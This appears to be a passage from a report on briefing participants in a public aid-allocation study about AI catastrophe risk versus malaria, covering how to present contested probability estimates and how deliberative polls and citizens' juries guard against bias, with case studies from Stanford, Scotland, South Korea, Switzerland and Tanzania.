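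The 5% figure from the 2023 researcher survey combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, and AI Impacts concedes that nobody knows how much of it was for literal extinction. Reporting that "researchers see a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone" is therefore wrong. Small changes in wording also affected the answers. When AI Impacts asked other researchers about the same outcome caused by humans' inability to control AI, the median was 10%. It should be no higher than 5% if the 5% covers every way AI could cause that outcome. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was inconsistent, but a briefer could double the headline figure by quoting the narrower question.

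Dates are easy to leave out, but someone who reads "a 10% chance" without one may think of the next few years. Under LEAP's assumption of rapid progress, the median probability was 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. Half of that 10% falls after 2050, when many of the aid study's participants will be dead.

The assumed policy is the hardest of the three to notice. At the Harvard event where Nate Soares spoke, the audience was asked to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". The median answer rose from the 40–60% range before the event to the 60–80% range afterwards. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares these answers with the researchers' 5% and names the added assumption as one possible reason for the gap. Another possible reason is that the audience had chosen to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone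 Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

For the aid study, the relevant probability is the one that assumes the foundation gives nothing extra to AI risk. Governments, companies and other donors would still do something to reduce the risk. A figure that assumes nobody intervenes, like Marcus Williams's 70%, would therefore overstate how much risk is left for the participants' money to reduce.

### Averaging 20% and 0.12%

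A committee that wants one number might try to combine the two sides. The simple average of the 2023 groups' medians is easy to work out:

(20% + 0.12%) ÷ 2 = 10.06%

Another common method is the geometric mean of the odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

1. Convert each probability to odds: 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25, and 0.0012 ÷ 0.9988 ≈ 0.0012.
2. Multiply the odds and take the square root: √(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.0173.
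3. Convert back to a probability: 0.0173 ÷ 1.0173 ≈ 1.7%.

The same two opinions therefore give one chance in 10 or one chance in 59.

The simple average is correct for someone who thinks one of the two groups has understood the problem but has no idea which. For that person, there is a 50% chance that the risk is 20% and a 50% chance that it is 0.12%, which averages to 10.06%. The geometric mean of the odds is the midpoint in proportional terms. The worried group's odds would have to fall by a factor of about 14 to reach it, and the skeptics' would have to rise by the same factor.

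Each method in effect lets one side decide the answer. If the skeptics had said 0.0012% instead of 0.12%, the simple average would still be 10%, because small answers barely affect it, but the geometric mean would fall from 1.7% to 0.17%. The geometric mean depends heavily on whether a skeptic means one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand, a difference few people can judge by intuition. A single answer of 0% makes it zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the 2022 tournament, leaves the zeros out of its geometric means, which removes the most skeptical forecasters.

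The geometric mean of the odds handles new evidence more consistently than a simple average. Suppose a laboratory accident doubles everyone's odds. The geometric mean also doubles, whether the committee pools the opinions before or after the accident. With a simple average, pooling before the accident gives 18.3% and pooling afterwards gives 16.8%. Statisticians care about this property, but a participant with $100 to divide may reasonably care more about the possibility that the worried group is right.

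Both calculations also give the groups equal weight, and the only reason for that is that the organisers recruited 11 people for each. If the skeptics counted three times as much, the results would be 5.1% and 0.45%. No formula can determine how much each side's opinion should count, so the committee would do better to print the 20% and the 0.12%, say who gave them, and leave out the average.

### One survey, four displays

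The committee has to choose how to report even a single survey. The table shows four accurate ways to report the researchers' answers from 2023. The last column is a guess at how participants would interpret each one.

| Display | What participants read | Likely impression |
|---|---|---|
| Median | "Half of the researchers said 5% or less." | The danger is small |
| Mean | "The researchers' average answer was 16%." | The danger is about as likely as rolling a six |
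| Range | "Nine in ten answers were between 0% and 70%." | Nobody knows anything |
| Distribution | "Of every 100 researchers, at least 50 said 5% or less, at least 38 said 10% or more, and about 5 said 70% or more." | Most see a small danger, and many see a large one |

The mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. Both figures are accurate, but a worried campaigner will quote the mean and a skeptic will quote the median. The distribution is the fairest of the four, but it takes the longest to read and is the hardest to follow.

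Even the distribution of researchers' best guesses omits how uncertain each researcher is. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that only about half of the variation in LEAP forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty. A chart with one dot per expert therefore makes the experts look surer than they are.

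Participants may ask a chatbot for a probability and get a neater answer than the briefing gives. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the 2023 survey question to 241 AI models. The median answer was 10%, and 90% of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. More expensive models tended to give higher figures. Kauk thinks the models mostly repeat what people have written, which would mean their answers are not independent judgements, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. If weeks pass between the briefing and the final questionnaire, the organisers could ask participants whether they consulted a chatbot.

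### What people do with a number

The largest effect on record comes from how the question asks for the number. As part of the 2022 tournament project, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% among people who answered in percentages. Another group first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower.

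The second group differed in both the examples and the format, so the result doesn't show which mattered. The examples may have worked as an anchor, a number that pulls later estimates towards it. Anchors can work even when they are plainly irrelevant. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) reports an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune spin and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

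A member of the institute's staff argued that the format should affect experts less because they already had considered views. A critic answered that an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would still change expert estimates enormously. AI Impacts notes that only one study has found the effect, and that researchers who have thought a lot about advanced AI give similar or slightly higher numbers than those who haven't. Nobody seems to have run the obvious test of asking AI researchers in both formats. In any case, the aid study's participants are closer to the public than to the experts.

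The aid study would create its own anchor, because participants divide $100 and a probability is also a number out of 100. Someone who reads "10%" could easily give $10 to AI risk because of that number, although a 10% chance doesn't imply that a tenth of the money should go to it. Giving people 20 tokens to divide would make the match less obvious.

Describing probabilities in words avoids anchoring people on a number, but the words are vague and readers may not take them as intended. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) showed people in 24 countries sentences from the UN climate panel's reports and asked what probabilities the phrases conveyed. The panel uses "very unlikely" for chances below 10%. Readers tended to choose numbers nearer to 50% than the panel intended, but their answers were closer to the intended meaning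 when the numerical range appeared beside the words. The sample briefing uses "very unlikely" to describe the view of skeptics whose median was 0.12%, and some participants will probably take it to mean 10% or 20%.

Natural frequencies, such as "10 out of 100", are often easier to reason with than percentages, but they can also make a danger more vivid. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor asked clinicians whether to discharge a psychiatric patient (*Violence risk assessment and risk communication*, 2000). Of those told that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit a violent act, 41% refused to discharge the patient. Of those told that similar patients had a 20% chance of doing so, 21% refused. One suggested explanation is that "20 out of 100" makes people picture the violent patients.

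AI catastrophe poses an extra difficulty because there is no group of 100 to count. "Ten out of 100" could make a participant think that ten people in every hundred will die. Even weather forecasts cause this kind of confusion. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked people in five cities what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" meant, and New York was the only city where a majority chose the meteorologists' meaning. Many Europeans thought it would rain for 30% of the day. A briefing could say "imagine 100 worlds like ours; this disaster happens in 10 of them", but the committee would have to check that people understood it.

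How the briefing presents disagreement also matters. In *Conflict Aversion*, Smithson (1999) found that people preferred two sources that gave the same vague estimate to two that gave different precise ones, and trusted the conflicting sources less. "Experts put the chance between 0.12% and 20%" may therefore sound more trustworthy than "one group says 0.12% and another says 20%". The second wording is more accurate, because the first suggests that all the experts accept the whole range.

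Admitting uncertainty need not reduce trust much. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people, using figures such as unemployment and migration. A numerical range lowered trust only slightly, while a verbal statement that the figure could be higher or lower reduced it more. The ranges were narrow, however, and one as wide as 0% to 70% might lead people to dismiss the figure altogether.

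### The case for showing no number

After such results, a committee might decide to leave numbers out. Probabilities are easiest to defend when an event has happened many times. ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Extinction of the human species*, notes that human extinction would take events that have been very rare or are unprecedented, so any estimate is deeply uncertain. Karger, who runs these tournaments, says that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". On this view, a figure such as 0.12% is more precise than the evidence supports, and printing it in a briefing makes a hunch look like a measurement.

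Probability estimates may also be useless to the people who receive them. *The Probability Conflation* (2023), a reply to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and colleagues, argues that better estimates have yet to show real benefits for decision makers, who it says are usually not well equipped to deal with them. This claim rests on experience in risk and insurance and concerns professionals. If it holds for them, it probably holds more strongly for a farmer who has an afternoon to think about AI.

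Those who favor showing probabilities reply that people will use a number anyway. Karger points out that anyone who thinks about a complex topic relies on implicit forecasts, and that published figures at least let people say where they disagree. AI Impacts argues that policy decisions are always bets on guesses about the future, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than those of whoever is deciding. Participants who hear only that "experts disagree" will supply their own figure, and it may be a strange one. *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* (Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin, 1999) found that people often say 50% when they mean that they don't know. A participant who gives human extinction from AI a 50% chance has a far higher estimate than most researchers.

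This reply is stronger for a spending decision than for a general discussion. Participants can discuss whether AI should be safer without any idea of the odds, but it is hard to divide $100 sensibly without a rough sense of whether the danger is nearer to one in 10 or one in 1,000. The committee should probably show numbers, but few of them, each with its source, date and meaning. Karger says that decision makers find it easier to rely on reasons than on an unexplained number, so the figures should come after the arguments. For example:

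> Nobody can calculate the chance of an AI disaster, so these numbers are guesses. In 2026 a group of AI experts estimated the chance that a disaster linked to AI would kill more than one in ten people on Earth by 2100. Their middle answer was 2% if AI improves slowly and 10% if it improves quickly. Other people who have studied the question closely give very different answers. In 2023 one small group said there was a 20% chance that AI would end humanity or ruin it for good by 2100. Another small group said about 0.1%, or one chance in 1,000.

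It still favours the experts who were willing to give a number, and a skeptic who thinks the whole exercise is meaningless is represented only in the first sentence. The foundation could give half the participants a version without figures. If the average sum for AI risk were the same in both groups, the committee's argument about the numbers would have been unnecessary.

### How much the money would reduce the risk

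Donors most need to know how much their money would reduce a risk, and none of the figures above measure that. The chance of a disaster only indicates how bad the problem is. A donor's $100 is better spent on a small risk that money can reduce than on a large one that it can't. Briefings often omit this information, perhaps because the public debate is about p(doom).

The committee can at least work out what AI funding would have to achieve to match malaria prevention. At the earlier round figure of $5,000 for each malaria death prevented, a billion dollars would prevent 200,000 deaths if every dollar did equally well. A billion dollars spent on AI risk would have to do the same on average. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive today, the share of the risk that the money must remove depends on how large the risk is:

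| Chance of catastrophe | Average deaths without the money | Share of the risk that $1 billion must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 billion | 1 part in 8,000 |
| 10% | 800 million | 1 part in 4,000 |
| 1.7% | 136 million | 1 part in 680 |
| 0.12% | 9.6 million | 1 part in 48 |

If the risk is 20%, as the worried group estimates, AI funding needs to reduce it only slightly to be the better choice. If it is 0.12%, as the skeptics estimate, the funding would have to remove about 2% of the risk per billion dollars, which is demanding for a field where even some worried experts see little progress. The average that the committee chose not to print would have mattered, because using 10% instead of 1.7% makes the target nearly six times easier to meet.

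The calculation leaves out future generations, and including them would strengthen the case for spending on AI risk. It also assumes that a catastrophe kills everyone and that the money can't do harm. Someone who thinks safety research helps companies build powerful AI sooner would reject the second assumption.

A skeptic's more basic objection is that the table makes AI funding look like a bargain without any evidence that it works. The number of possible deaths is so large that almost any guess about the benefit of funding will make it look worthwhile, and nobody can tell by intuition whether a billion dollars removes one part in 4,000 of the risk or one part in 4 million. But leaving the calculation out favours malaria, which is then the only cause with a result per $100.

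Direct evidence is scarce. The closest comes from a study by Saeri and colleagues, in which experts estimated each risk twice. For the second estimate, they assumed that governments and organisations made "pragmatic, cost-effective efforts" (*[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*). The difference between the two estimates is an expert guess at what a serious effort across society would achieve by 2030. That effort has no cost estimate, and it is much larger than a charity's grant to a few researchers.

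The committee could keep the table for its own use and tell participants this:

> Nobody has measured how much a donation reduces the danger from AI. A donation might pay for research that helps prevent a disaster, or it might make no difference. Even people who are very worried about AI disagree about this.

Before participants divide the money, the questionnaire should ask how much they think $1 billion would reduce the danger, with answers such as "not at all", "a little" and "a lot". Two people might each give AI risk $5, one because the danger seems tiny and the other because it seems enormous but impossible for charity to reduce. The foundation would want to know each person's reason, since better evidence that the research works might persuade the second person to give more and would probably matter much less to the first.

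## How deliberative polls and citizens' juries guard against bias

A study can be biased even when its experts are well chosen, its text is fair and its numbers are careful. A participant in the aid study might read a balanced page about AI risk, then spend an hour beside someone who dominates the discussion. The next session might set a charming expert against a dull one, and a neighbour might watch the participant fill in the questionnaire. Deliberative polls and citizens' juries have procedures for most of these problems, but each procedure deals with only some kinds of bias. Organisers sometimes answer a complaint about one kind of bias by citing a procedure that deals with another.

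### From the briefing to the questionnaire in a deliberative poll

The table lists the usual safeguards in the order participants meet them, with examples from the aid study.

| Safeguard | A bias it could catch | A bias it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A mixed committee reviews the briefing | A slogan such as "$100 saves a child" | An assumption that every committee member shares |
| The briefing gives arguments for and against each proposal | A proposal with no stated drawback | The absence of a proposal, such as a new clinic |
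| Moderators stay passive | A moderator who praises one answer | A participant's false claim that nobody in the group can correct |
| The groups write the questions | The organisers' failure to mention something people care about | An omission that participants know too little to notice |
| Competing experts answer | An exaggeration that a rival can correct on the spot | A point on which the invited experts agree and absent ones don't |
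| The final questionnaire is private | Pressure to give the answer the group expects | A change of mind that a slanted briefing has already caused |

A passive moderator keeps the discussion moving but offers no facts or opinions. Stanford's online polls use software as the moderator. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024), the platform manages the queue of speakers, prompts people who haven't volunteered to talk, intervenes when someone is uncivil and takes the group through the proposals. Software can't reveal an opinion through facial expressions, and it applies the same rules in every group. But it also keeps every group to the organisers' agenda, even if that agenda is narrow.

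Human facilitators vary more. Scotland's Climate Assembly brought 106 people together online over seven weekends in 2020 and 2021. Researchers who observed its small groups saw some facilitators let dominant speakers go on too long and others write down members' contributions wrongly, which the members didn't always notice. Most members still thought well of the facilitators. On average, 92% felt included, according to *Scotland's Climate Assembly*, the Scottish Government's research report on the project.

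In 2021 the Stanford lab ran a deliberative poll on climate and energy, and the organisers later answered written questions from a webinar audience. Several people asked whether the event had steered its participants. The replies, which the Stanford Woods Institute published, are uneven. Asked how they kept the briefing and the experts from being biased, the organisers said that diverse experts had vetted the material and that "the proof is in the evaluations by participants", citing figures such as the 83% who found the briefing valuable. But people can value a slanted briefing, especially if they can't tell that it is slanted. Another person asked how anyone could know that this wasn't a "push poll", a survey designed to move people towards an answer. The organisers replied that they had worked hard to get a representative sample, which doesn't prevent the briefing from being slanted.

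Their better answer was that the expert panels included people from the oil and gas industry, who had good reason to object to a one-sided claim about fossil fuels.

An audience member noticed that most of the poll's 72 proposals involved new technology and would change everyday life little. The organisers agreed that they had asked only "one or two questions" about measures that would affect people more directly, and said those had less support. Fair arguments for and against each proposal would not have corrected this imbalance in the choice of proposals.

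The organisers also reported that the 104 small groups generally moved in the same direction. This makes it unlikely that a few forceful talkers caused the overall shift. But either good evidence or a slanted briefing could have caused it, because every group had the same material and experts.

### How a citizens' jury handles its witnesses

A jury relies more on live testimony, so most of its safeguards concern the witnesses. The best practical account is *Experts and evidence in public decision making* (Roberts and Lightbody, 2017), which reviews ten projects on energy and the environment, mostly citizens' juries.

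In most of the ten projects, the oversight panel decided before the jurors arrived which themes or viewpoints they should hear. The panel may catch a missing argument, but probably only if one of its members holds that view. It can also check the witnesses' sources in advance. Roberts and Lightbody don't think it should go much further, because the witnesses have to judge for themselves what is important to say.

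The witness instructions come next, and should tell each witness whether to inform the jury, argue for a position or challenge the other witnesses, and how to behave during questions and coffee breaks. A witness who chats to jurors during a break is giving evidence that no opponent can answer. Instructions can prevent misunderstandings about the witness's role, but they do little about bias that the witness can't see. In the Scottish wind farm juries, some presentations had missing or poor references, yet every witness thought their own were fine.

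Organisers also need to explain the witnesses' roles to participants. Scotland's Climate Assembly had "informants", whom the organisers considered fairly neutral, and "advocates", whom they encouraged to take a position. The organisers didn't explain the difference well, and advocates also answered members' questions about the evidence, so some members may have mistaken an advocate's answer for a neutral one.

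Cross-examination lets jurors test a claim by questioning the person who made it. It works less well when two witnesses contradict each other on something technical. When this happened, the wind farm jurors worried about where the "facts" and "truth" lay, and they responded strongly to anecdotes and emotional stories. Roberts and Lightbody warn that competing claims can take over the discussion and distract a jury from its task. In several projects, questioning the witnesses together as a panel helped jurors find out why the witnesses disagreed. For example, if one witness says AI progress is very fast and another says it is slow, jurors who question them together might learn that one is talking about what AI can do in a test and the other about how quickly companies adopt it.

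Jurors often realise what they should have asked only after the witness has left. Recalling witnesses solves this and lets the jury ask them about claims made by later witnesses. The wind farm organisers had witnesses answer some later questions in writing, which is cheaper but doesn't let jurors press a witness who gives an evasive answer. Neither is easy to arrange, and few of the wind farm witnesses said they would take part in a similar project again. In another project, all the witnesses could stay and watch the whole process, and they were much happier with the jury's discussions.

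The last safeguard is a published record of who spoke and what they said, which lets outsiders find a bias that everyone in the room missed. Scotland's Climate Assembly put its evidence videos online, and the government's researchers analysed 63 presentations. Only 19% had any content on adapting to a changed climate, as opposed to cutting emissions, and the members' recommendations had a similar gap. The researchers found this imbalance only after the members had finished their work.

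### AmericaSpeaks and the funder's motives

In 2010 AmericaSpeaks, an organisation that ran large public forums, held a series called "Our Budget, Our Economy". The economist Dean Baker criticised the discussion materials, pointed out that a prominent conservative had helped to fund the forums, and dismissed them as a "propaganda exercise". *Is Deliberation Neutral?* (Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger, 2010) discusses this alongside criticism from the opposite direction by the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, who suspected that many supporters of deliberation wanted particular policies more than they wanted democracy, and wrote of a "power grab by the articulate class".

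Baker's two objections need different answers. Organisers can deal with a complaint about the materials by going through them line by line with the critic. A complaint about the funder is harder to deal with, because a funder can influence people without changing the briefing. Someone who wants the public to worry about a problem can pay for a completely fair discussion of it, and people will still take the invitation as a sign that the problem deserves a day of their time. The aid study has the same weakness, which editing the briefing cannot fix. By offering AI risk as one of only two places to put the money, the foundation implies that AI risk belongs in the same class as malaria, and some participants will give it a few dollars for that reason alone.

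Gastil and colleagues proposed testing whether organisers successfully pursue a hidden agenda by checking if the results of many events lean the same way. They examined 65 survey statements from deliberative polls in the United States, Britain, Australia and Denmark, all statements on which participants had significantly changed their views, and coded each for the values it expressed. Participants tended to move towards cosmopolitan, egalitarian and collectivist positions. The clearest shifts were on statements of fact.

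This is weak evidence of an agenda. The researchers had data only on the statements where opinion had moved, so they couldn't tell how often deliberation leaves opinion unchanged, and the sample was too small to reveal minor patterns. The facts may also have favoured those positions. Gastil and colleagues suggest another explanation, that deliberation may put people in an egalitarian and collectivist frame of mind because they are expected to treat one another as equals and look for the common good. If so, part of the bias comes from the format, and vetting would not remove it.

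In the aid study, the effect could favour either cause, since both help other people. Thinking about the common good might lead participants to prioritise a danger to all of humanity, while thinking about equality might lead them to prioritise children who die because they lack a bed net.

### South Korea's two reactors

The most careful briefing in any of these disputes comes from South Korea. In 2017 an independent committee ran a deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, on which work had stopped. According to Participedia, an online database of public participation projects, 478 people attended an orientation in September and 471 of them later voted. In between, they received a 70-page sourcebook with four chapters:

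1. The committee explained how the poll would work.
2. The committee described the science of nuclear power and its history in Korea.
3. The main organisations on one side made their case.
4. The main organisations on the other side made theirs.

The committee also had a panel of nuclear experts check the contents. In a randomly chosen half of the copies, the last two chapters appeared in reverse order. Each reader still read one side first, but any advantage from going first should roughly cancel out across the whole sample. Researchers could measure that advantage by comparing the two halves. The aid study could do the same with its malaria and AI sections for almost no money. Swapping the order doesn't help if one side writes better than the other.

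As the committee's deadline approached, *An unfair conclusion*, an opinion piece in Korea JoongAng Daily, accused the government of a methodical campaign to stop the reactors. Its complaint concerned events outside the poll. For example, it said officials had brushed aside the news that a Korean reactor design had won approval for export to Europe. President Moon Jae-in answered that the government had stayed neutral and had not intervened in the committee's work.

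None of the poll's internal safeguards could settle this, because participants lived at home for weeks between the orientation and the vote and could follow the news like everyone else. A control group would solve the problem only if a government campaign influenced it and the participants equally, but people who are about to vote on a question may follow news about it more closely.

The participants voted to finish the reactors, and the government accepted the result. The government's critics said it wanted the opposite outcome, so it is hard to argue that official pressure decided the vote, although it may have reduced the majority.

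The losing side's reaction is more informative than the winners', and it was mixed. Korea Exposé's *Under Moon* quotes Daul Jang, a Greenpeace campaigner who had taken part as an expert. Jang objected to having nine reactors in one cluster but welcomed a decision made "through public debate rather than by industry and government insiders", and hoped to see the method used again. An anti-nuclear campaigner who had monitored the process was angry about the result and thought the government should have done more to inform participants.

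Hwang (2022), in *Public deliberation in Korean society*, found flaws in the representativeness and inclusiveness of this poll and a later one on college admissions, and called for better planning and oversight. Little of the later criticism concerned the sourcebook.

### Extinction Rebellion leaves Scotland's Climate Assembly

Scotland's dispute was about the oversight body itself. The protest group Extinction Rebellion (XR) had campaigned for a climate assembly, and two of its members joined the Stewarding Group, which had more than 20 members and advised on the assembly's design. Both resigned about a week before the assembly first met in November 2020.

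In Bella Caledonia's *If Citizens Assemblies are the way forward, why is XR no longer* (2020), XR explained why it had withdrawn. It said it had joined after civil servants assured it that the assembly would decide for itself how serious the crisis was and how far to go. XR had since come to believe that the secretariat, largely made up of civil servants on secondment, was treating the government's target of net zero emissions by 2045 as fixed. XR also objected to the choice of experts. It had proposed the climate economist Julia Steinberger to lead the evidence on the economy, alongside more conventional voices. According to XR, the secretariat explicitly rejected Steinberger for having voiced support for XR. The secretariat also rejected Jason Hickel, an economist who argues against endless growth.

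In The Herald, a spokesman for the assembly replied that it had invited XR to include a range of perspectives, and that members had to hear balanced evidence from a range of experts. A Scottish Government spokesman said that ministers had no influence over the meetings, and defended the 2045 target as the limit of what was achievable. Neither spokesman addressed Steinberger's rejection, and the government's reply probably did little to reassure anyone who thought members could not question the target.

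Before it left, XR had its largest success over the wording of the question. Civil servants had suggested "How should Scotland respond to climate change?", but XR persuaded the Stewarding Group to hold a workshop on the wording, at which XR and the government each chose experts to speak. The group settled on asking how Scotland should "change to tackle the climate emergency" effectively and fairly. In a later poll, 65% of the Scottish public agreed that this was the right question. But one of the organisers told the government's researchers that such a value-laden question invited the reply "that's the sort of answer you'll get". An oversight group can therefore add a slant as well as remove one, because the members who care most about a word such as "emergency" may get their way.

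The resignation's effect is harder to judge. In Grassroots to Global's *Reflecting on interacting with a government-led Climate Citizens Assembly*, written a month later, the two former members thought the secretariat had at least begun to discuss doing some of what they had asked for, and that politicians in the Stewarding Group had become more willing to speak up. They admitted it was too early to tell whether anything would come of this. By March 2021, 85% of the assembly's members had asked for an additional weekend, according to The Edinburgh Reporter's *Extinction Rebellion protest at Holyrood* (2021), and they got it. A commentator sympathetic to XR's complaint judged in Bella Caledonia's *How should Scotland change to tackle the climate emergency?* that the assembly had turned out "better than expected".

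The government's researchers, who worked with an academic from Newcastle University, supported parts of both accounts. They noted that XR left before anyone had decided what evidence the members would hear, so its claim that they would get only half the spectrum was a prediction. But their interviews suggest that the prediction had some basis. The secretariat made many of the decisions about evidence, and the group of experts involved in them shrank over time. One interviewee thought that relying on existing networks had produced a "narrowness of perspectives". The organisers seem never to have agreed on what would count as balance, and they had no structured system for experts to review one another's evidence. The Scottish Government report recommends that future assemblies agree on a definition of balance and set up such a system. Most members, though, thought the information was fair.

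Under the terms the Scottish Government published for the Stewarding Group, minutes and details of the group's advice were to go on the assembly's website. XR's representatives complained that even the group's own members didn't receive the minutes between meetings. They advise anyone who joins such a group to find out at the start who keeps the record, who can overrule whom and who selects the members.

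An earlier assembly, Climate Assembly UK, drew complaints from both sides. Extinction Rebellion objected that the assembly had to work within existing government policy. Net Zero Watch, a group that campaigns against net zero policies, complained that almost all the speakers came from the personal networks of four "Expert Leads", that most were activists, and that nobody told the members about the speakers' backgrounds. Both complaints could be true, because an assembly could choose its speakers from a narrow circle of activists and also stop members from questioning government policy. Criticism from both sides therefore doesn't show that the balance was right, though organisers sometimes treat it as a sign that it was.

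The aid study's committee should plan for a resignation too. When XR left, the Stewarding Group lost its most persistent critics just as the experts were starting to choose the evidence. The foundation could let any committee member attach a signed objection to the published briefing, giving critics a reason to stay. If an organisation leaves anyway, another with similar views should take its seat before work continues.

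### How three AI exercises applied the safeguards

Stanford's national poll of October 2025 has the strongest record. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* links to the briefing and the final report, so anyone can check the text that participants read. The lab compared 202 participants from across the United States with a control group of 273, and 52 participants from Colorado with a control group of 67. The Colorado groups were too small to show much, because in a simple comparison of that size a gap of up to about 18 percentage points could be chance.

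The poll took its proposals from Colorado's Consumer AI Act, which deals with algorithms that help make decisions about people in areas such as work, health care and housing. The poll did not cover generative AI, which produces text and images. Using an existing law as the agenda is a sensible way to stop organisers from inventing proposals that suit them, but it also means that the legislators who wrote the law decided which AI problems the participants would discuss.

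In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent four days discussing AI. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) calls neutrality a central principle of the event. The centre, which is part of a technical university in Lausanne, organised the assembly with the University of Geneva and left the design and facilitation to Demoscan, a separate association. Participants approved the final wording of their proposals as they watched an editor change the text on a large screen, which guards against the kind of mistake some of the Scottish facilitators made.

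The choice of speakers was less careful. Marcel Salathé of the AI Center, one of the organisers, spoke on both days. His introduction to AI on the first day included Swiss AI initiatives. In one of its 20 proposals, the assembly then called for lasting public funding for AI research, citing examples that included EPFL itself and Apertus, a Swiss AI project. On average, participants also left with a more favourable view of AI.

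This doesn't prove that the talk influenced the proposal. In a survey of 734 residents before the assembly, 57% highly trusted universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies, so participants may have wanted to fund universities anyway. Participants also rated EPFL highly for neutrality. But a research centre that could benefit from the recommendations should not have given the opening talk, and another speaker would have been easy to find.

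The UK's People's Panel on AI, by contrast, got much of its information from speeches meant for other audiences. The campaign organisation Connected by Data set it up in November 2023 to follow the AI Fringe, a series of public events held around the government's AI Safety Summit. On one day, according to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023), members attended Fringe sessions on the future of work, watched recordings of the summit's closing session and heard from an expert panel. The Fringe and summit speakers could not have written their speeches to steer the members, but nobody had checked the speeches for balance.

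The panel's advisory group had a conflict of interest because it included a director of Milltown Partners, the firm that ran the Fringe (Connected by Data, 2024). Milltown and Connected by Data were also on the editorial team for the AI Fringe report, which has a section on the panel's views. Milltown therefore had a reason to want the panel to review its event favourably, though the names of those involved are public.

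None of these three exercises briefed participants specifically on AI catastrophe. The People's Panel came closest, because the summit had focused on the safety of frontier AI (the most advanced systems), but the Fringe was meant to widen the discussion beyond that subject. The national poll's agenda did not include AI catastrophe, and the Swiss programme lists no session on it.

Lack of public interest doesn't explain the Swiss omission. In the survey beforehand, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, and 59% were that concerned about job losses. Yet when the participants chose the assembly's five main issues, after two days of talks and discussion, they included work but not loss of control. Their opening statement does call for limits on AI's power to make decisions by itself. They may have thought that a Swiss assembly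 could do more about retraining workers than about uncontrollable AI, or they may have heard more about the subjects they chose.

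## Briefing poor and less literate participants

Many of the aid study's 800 participants might be unable to read an information sheet, however fair it was. Two well-documented projects briefed people in this position on complicated policy questions. One was a deliberative poll in Tanzania that included a randomised experiment. The other was a citizens' jury of poor farmers in India, after which a British research institute withdrew its own report from sale.

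### Tanzania's natural gas

In 2010 Tanzania discovered offshore natural gas later valued at about fifteen times the country's yearly economic output. Policymakers privately doubted that subsistence farmers could deliberate about what to do with it. *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse* (Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2015 deliberative poll that tested whether they could. One of the four researchers, James Fishkin, designed the method and so had some stake in its success.

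The researchers and REPOA, a Tanzanian think tank, brought together specialists and political leaders in Dar es Salaam to set the agenda. Over several meetings, they chose six topics, drawing loosely on an international charter for managing natural resources. Five were about policy: whether to sell the gas abroad, whether to save the revenue, whether to give cash to households, whether to favour social services over infrastructure, and how much outsiders should oversee the money. The sixth was what people knew about the gas.

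Participants did not have to read the main briefing, which was a video of about 30 minutes on the arguments for and against each option. Researchers, industry representatives, civil society leaders, government agencies and politicians from all three major parties contributed to the script and approved it.

Interviewers first questioned 2,001 adults in 200 villages and urban neighbourhoods. The researchers invited seven in ten respondents in a randomly chosen half of these places to watch the video, and all 702 did. They then invited a random 401 of the viewers to a two-day event in Dar es Salaam, with travel and accommodation paid, and 370 came. Those who attended discussed the gas in groups of about 15 and put questions to panels of experts. Everyone in the study received a free mobile phone, and some weeks later interviewers rang to ask the questions again and reached 93% of them.

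*Democratic Deliberation and the Resource Curse* (Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues, 2022) gives each group's average answers before and after. The table shows some of these averages converted to a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral and 100 is full support.

| Proposal | No video | Video only | Video and deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell the gas for revenue instead of using it for cheap electricity | 60 → 70 | 58 → 72 | 59 → 80 |
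| Give cash to households with children or elderly people | 74 → 70 | 69 → 71 | 74 → 61 |
| Spend on health and education before roads and power lines | 67 → 62 | 71 → 63 | 63 → 72 |
| Save the money instead of spending it now | 40 → 26 | 42 → 28 | 43 → 28 |

Support for saving fell by 15 points among the people who deliberated, and by almost as much in the comparison group, who had seen none of the material. Without that group, the organisers might have reported that deliberation caused the whole drop. The news may have changed opinions everywhere, or people may answer differently by phone than face to face.

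On the other three proposals, by contrast, deliberation raised support for selling the gas and for social services, and lowered support for cash payments. The video alone had no significant effect on any of the five policy topics. It did raise scores on the gas quiz by 0.13 standard deviations, compared with 0.33 for the video and deliberation together.

Sandefur and colleagues conclude that deliberation changed people's views and that the information did not. I would be more cautious, because the experiment compared half an hour of video with half an hour of video plus two days of discussion and expert answers. The people who went to Dar es Salaam therefore got much more information as well as more conversation. The result does show that a single screening of a balanced video may not change opinions.

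### Learning, or the experts' agenda?

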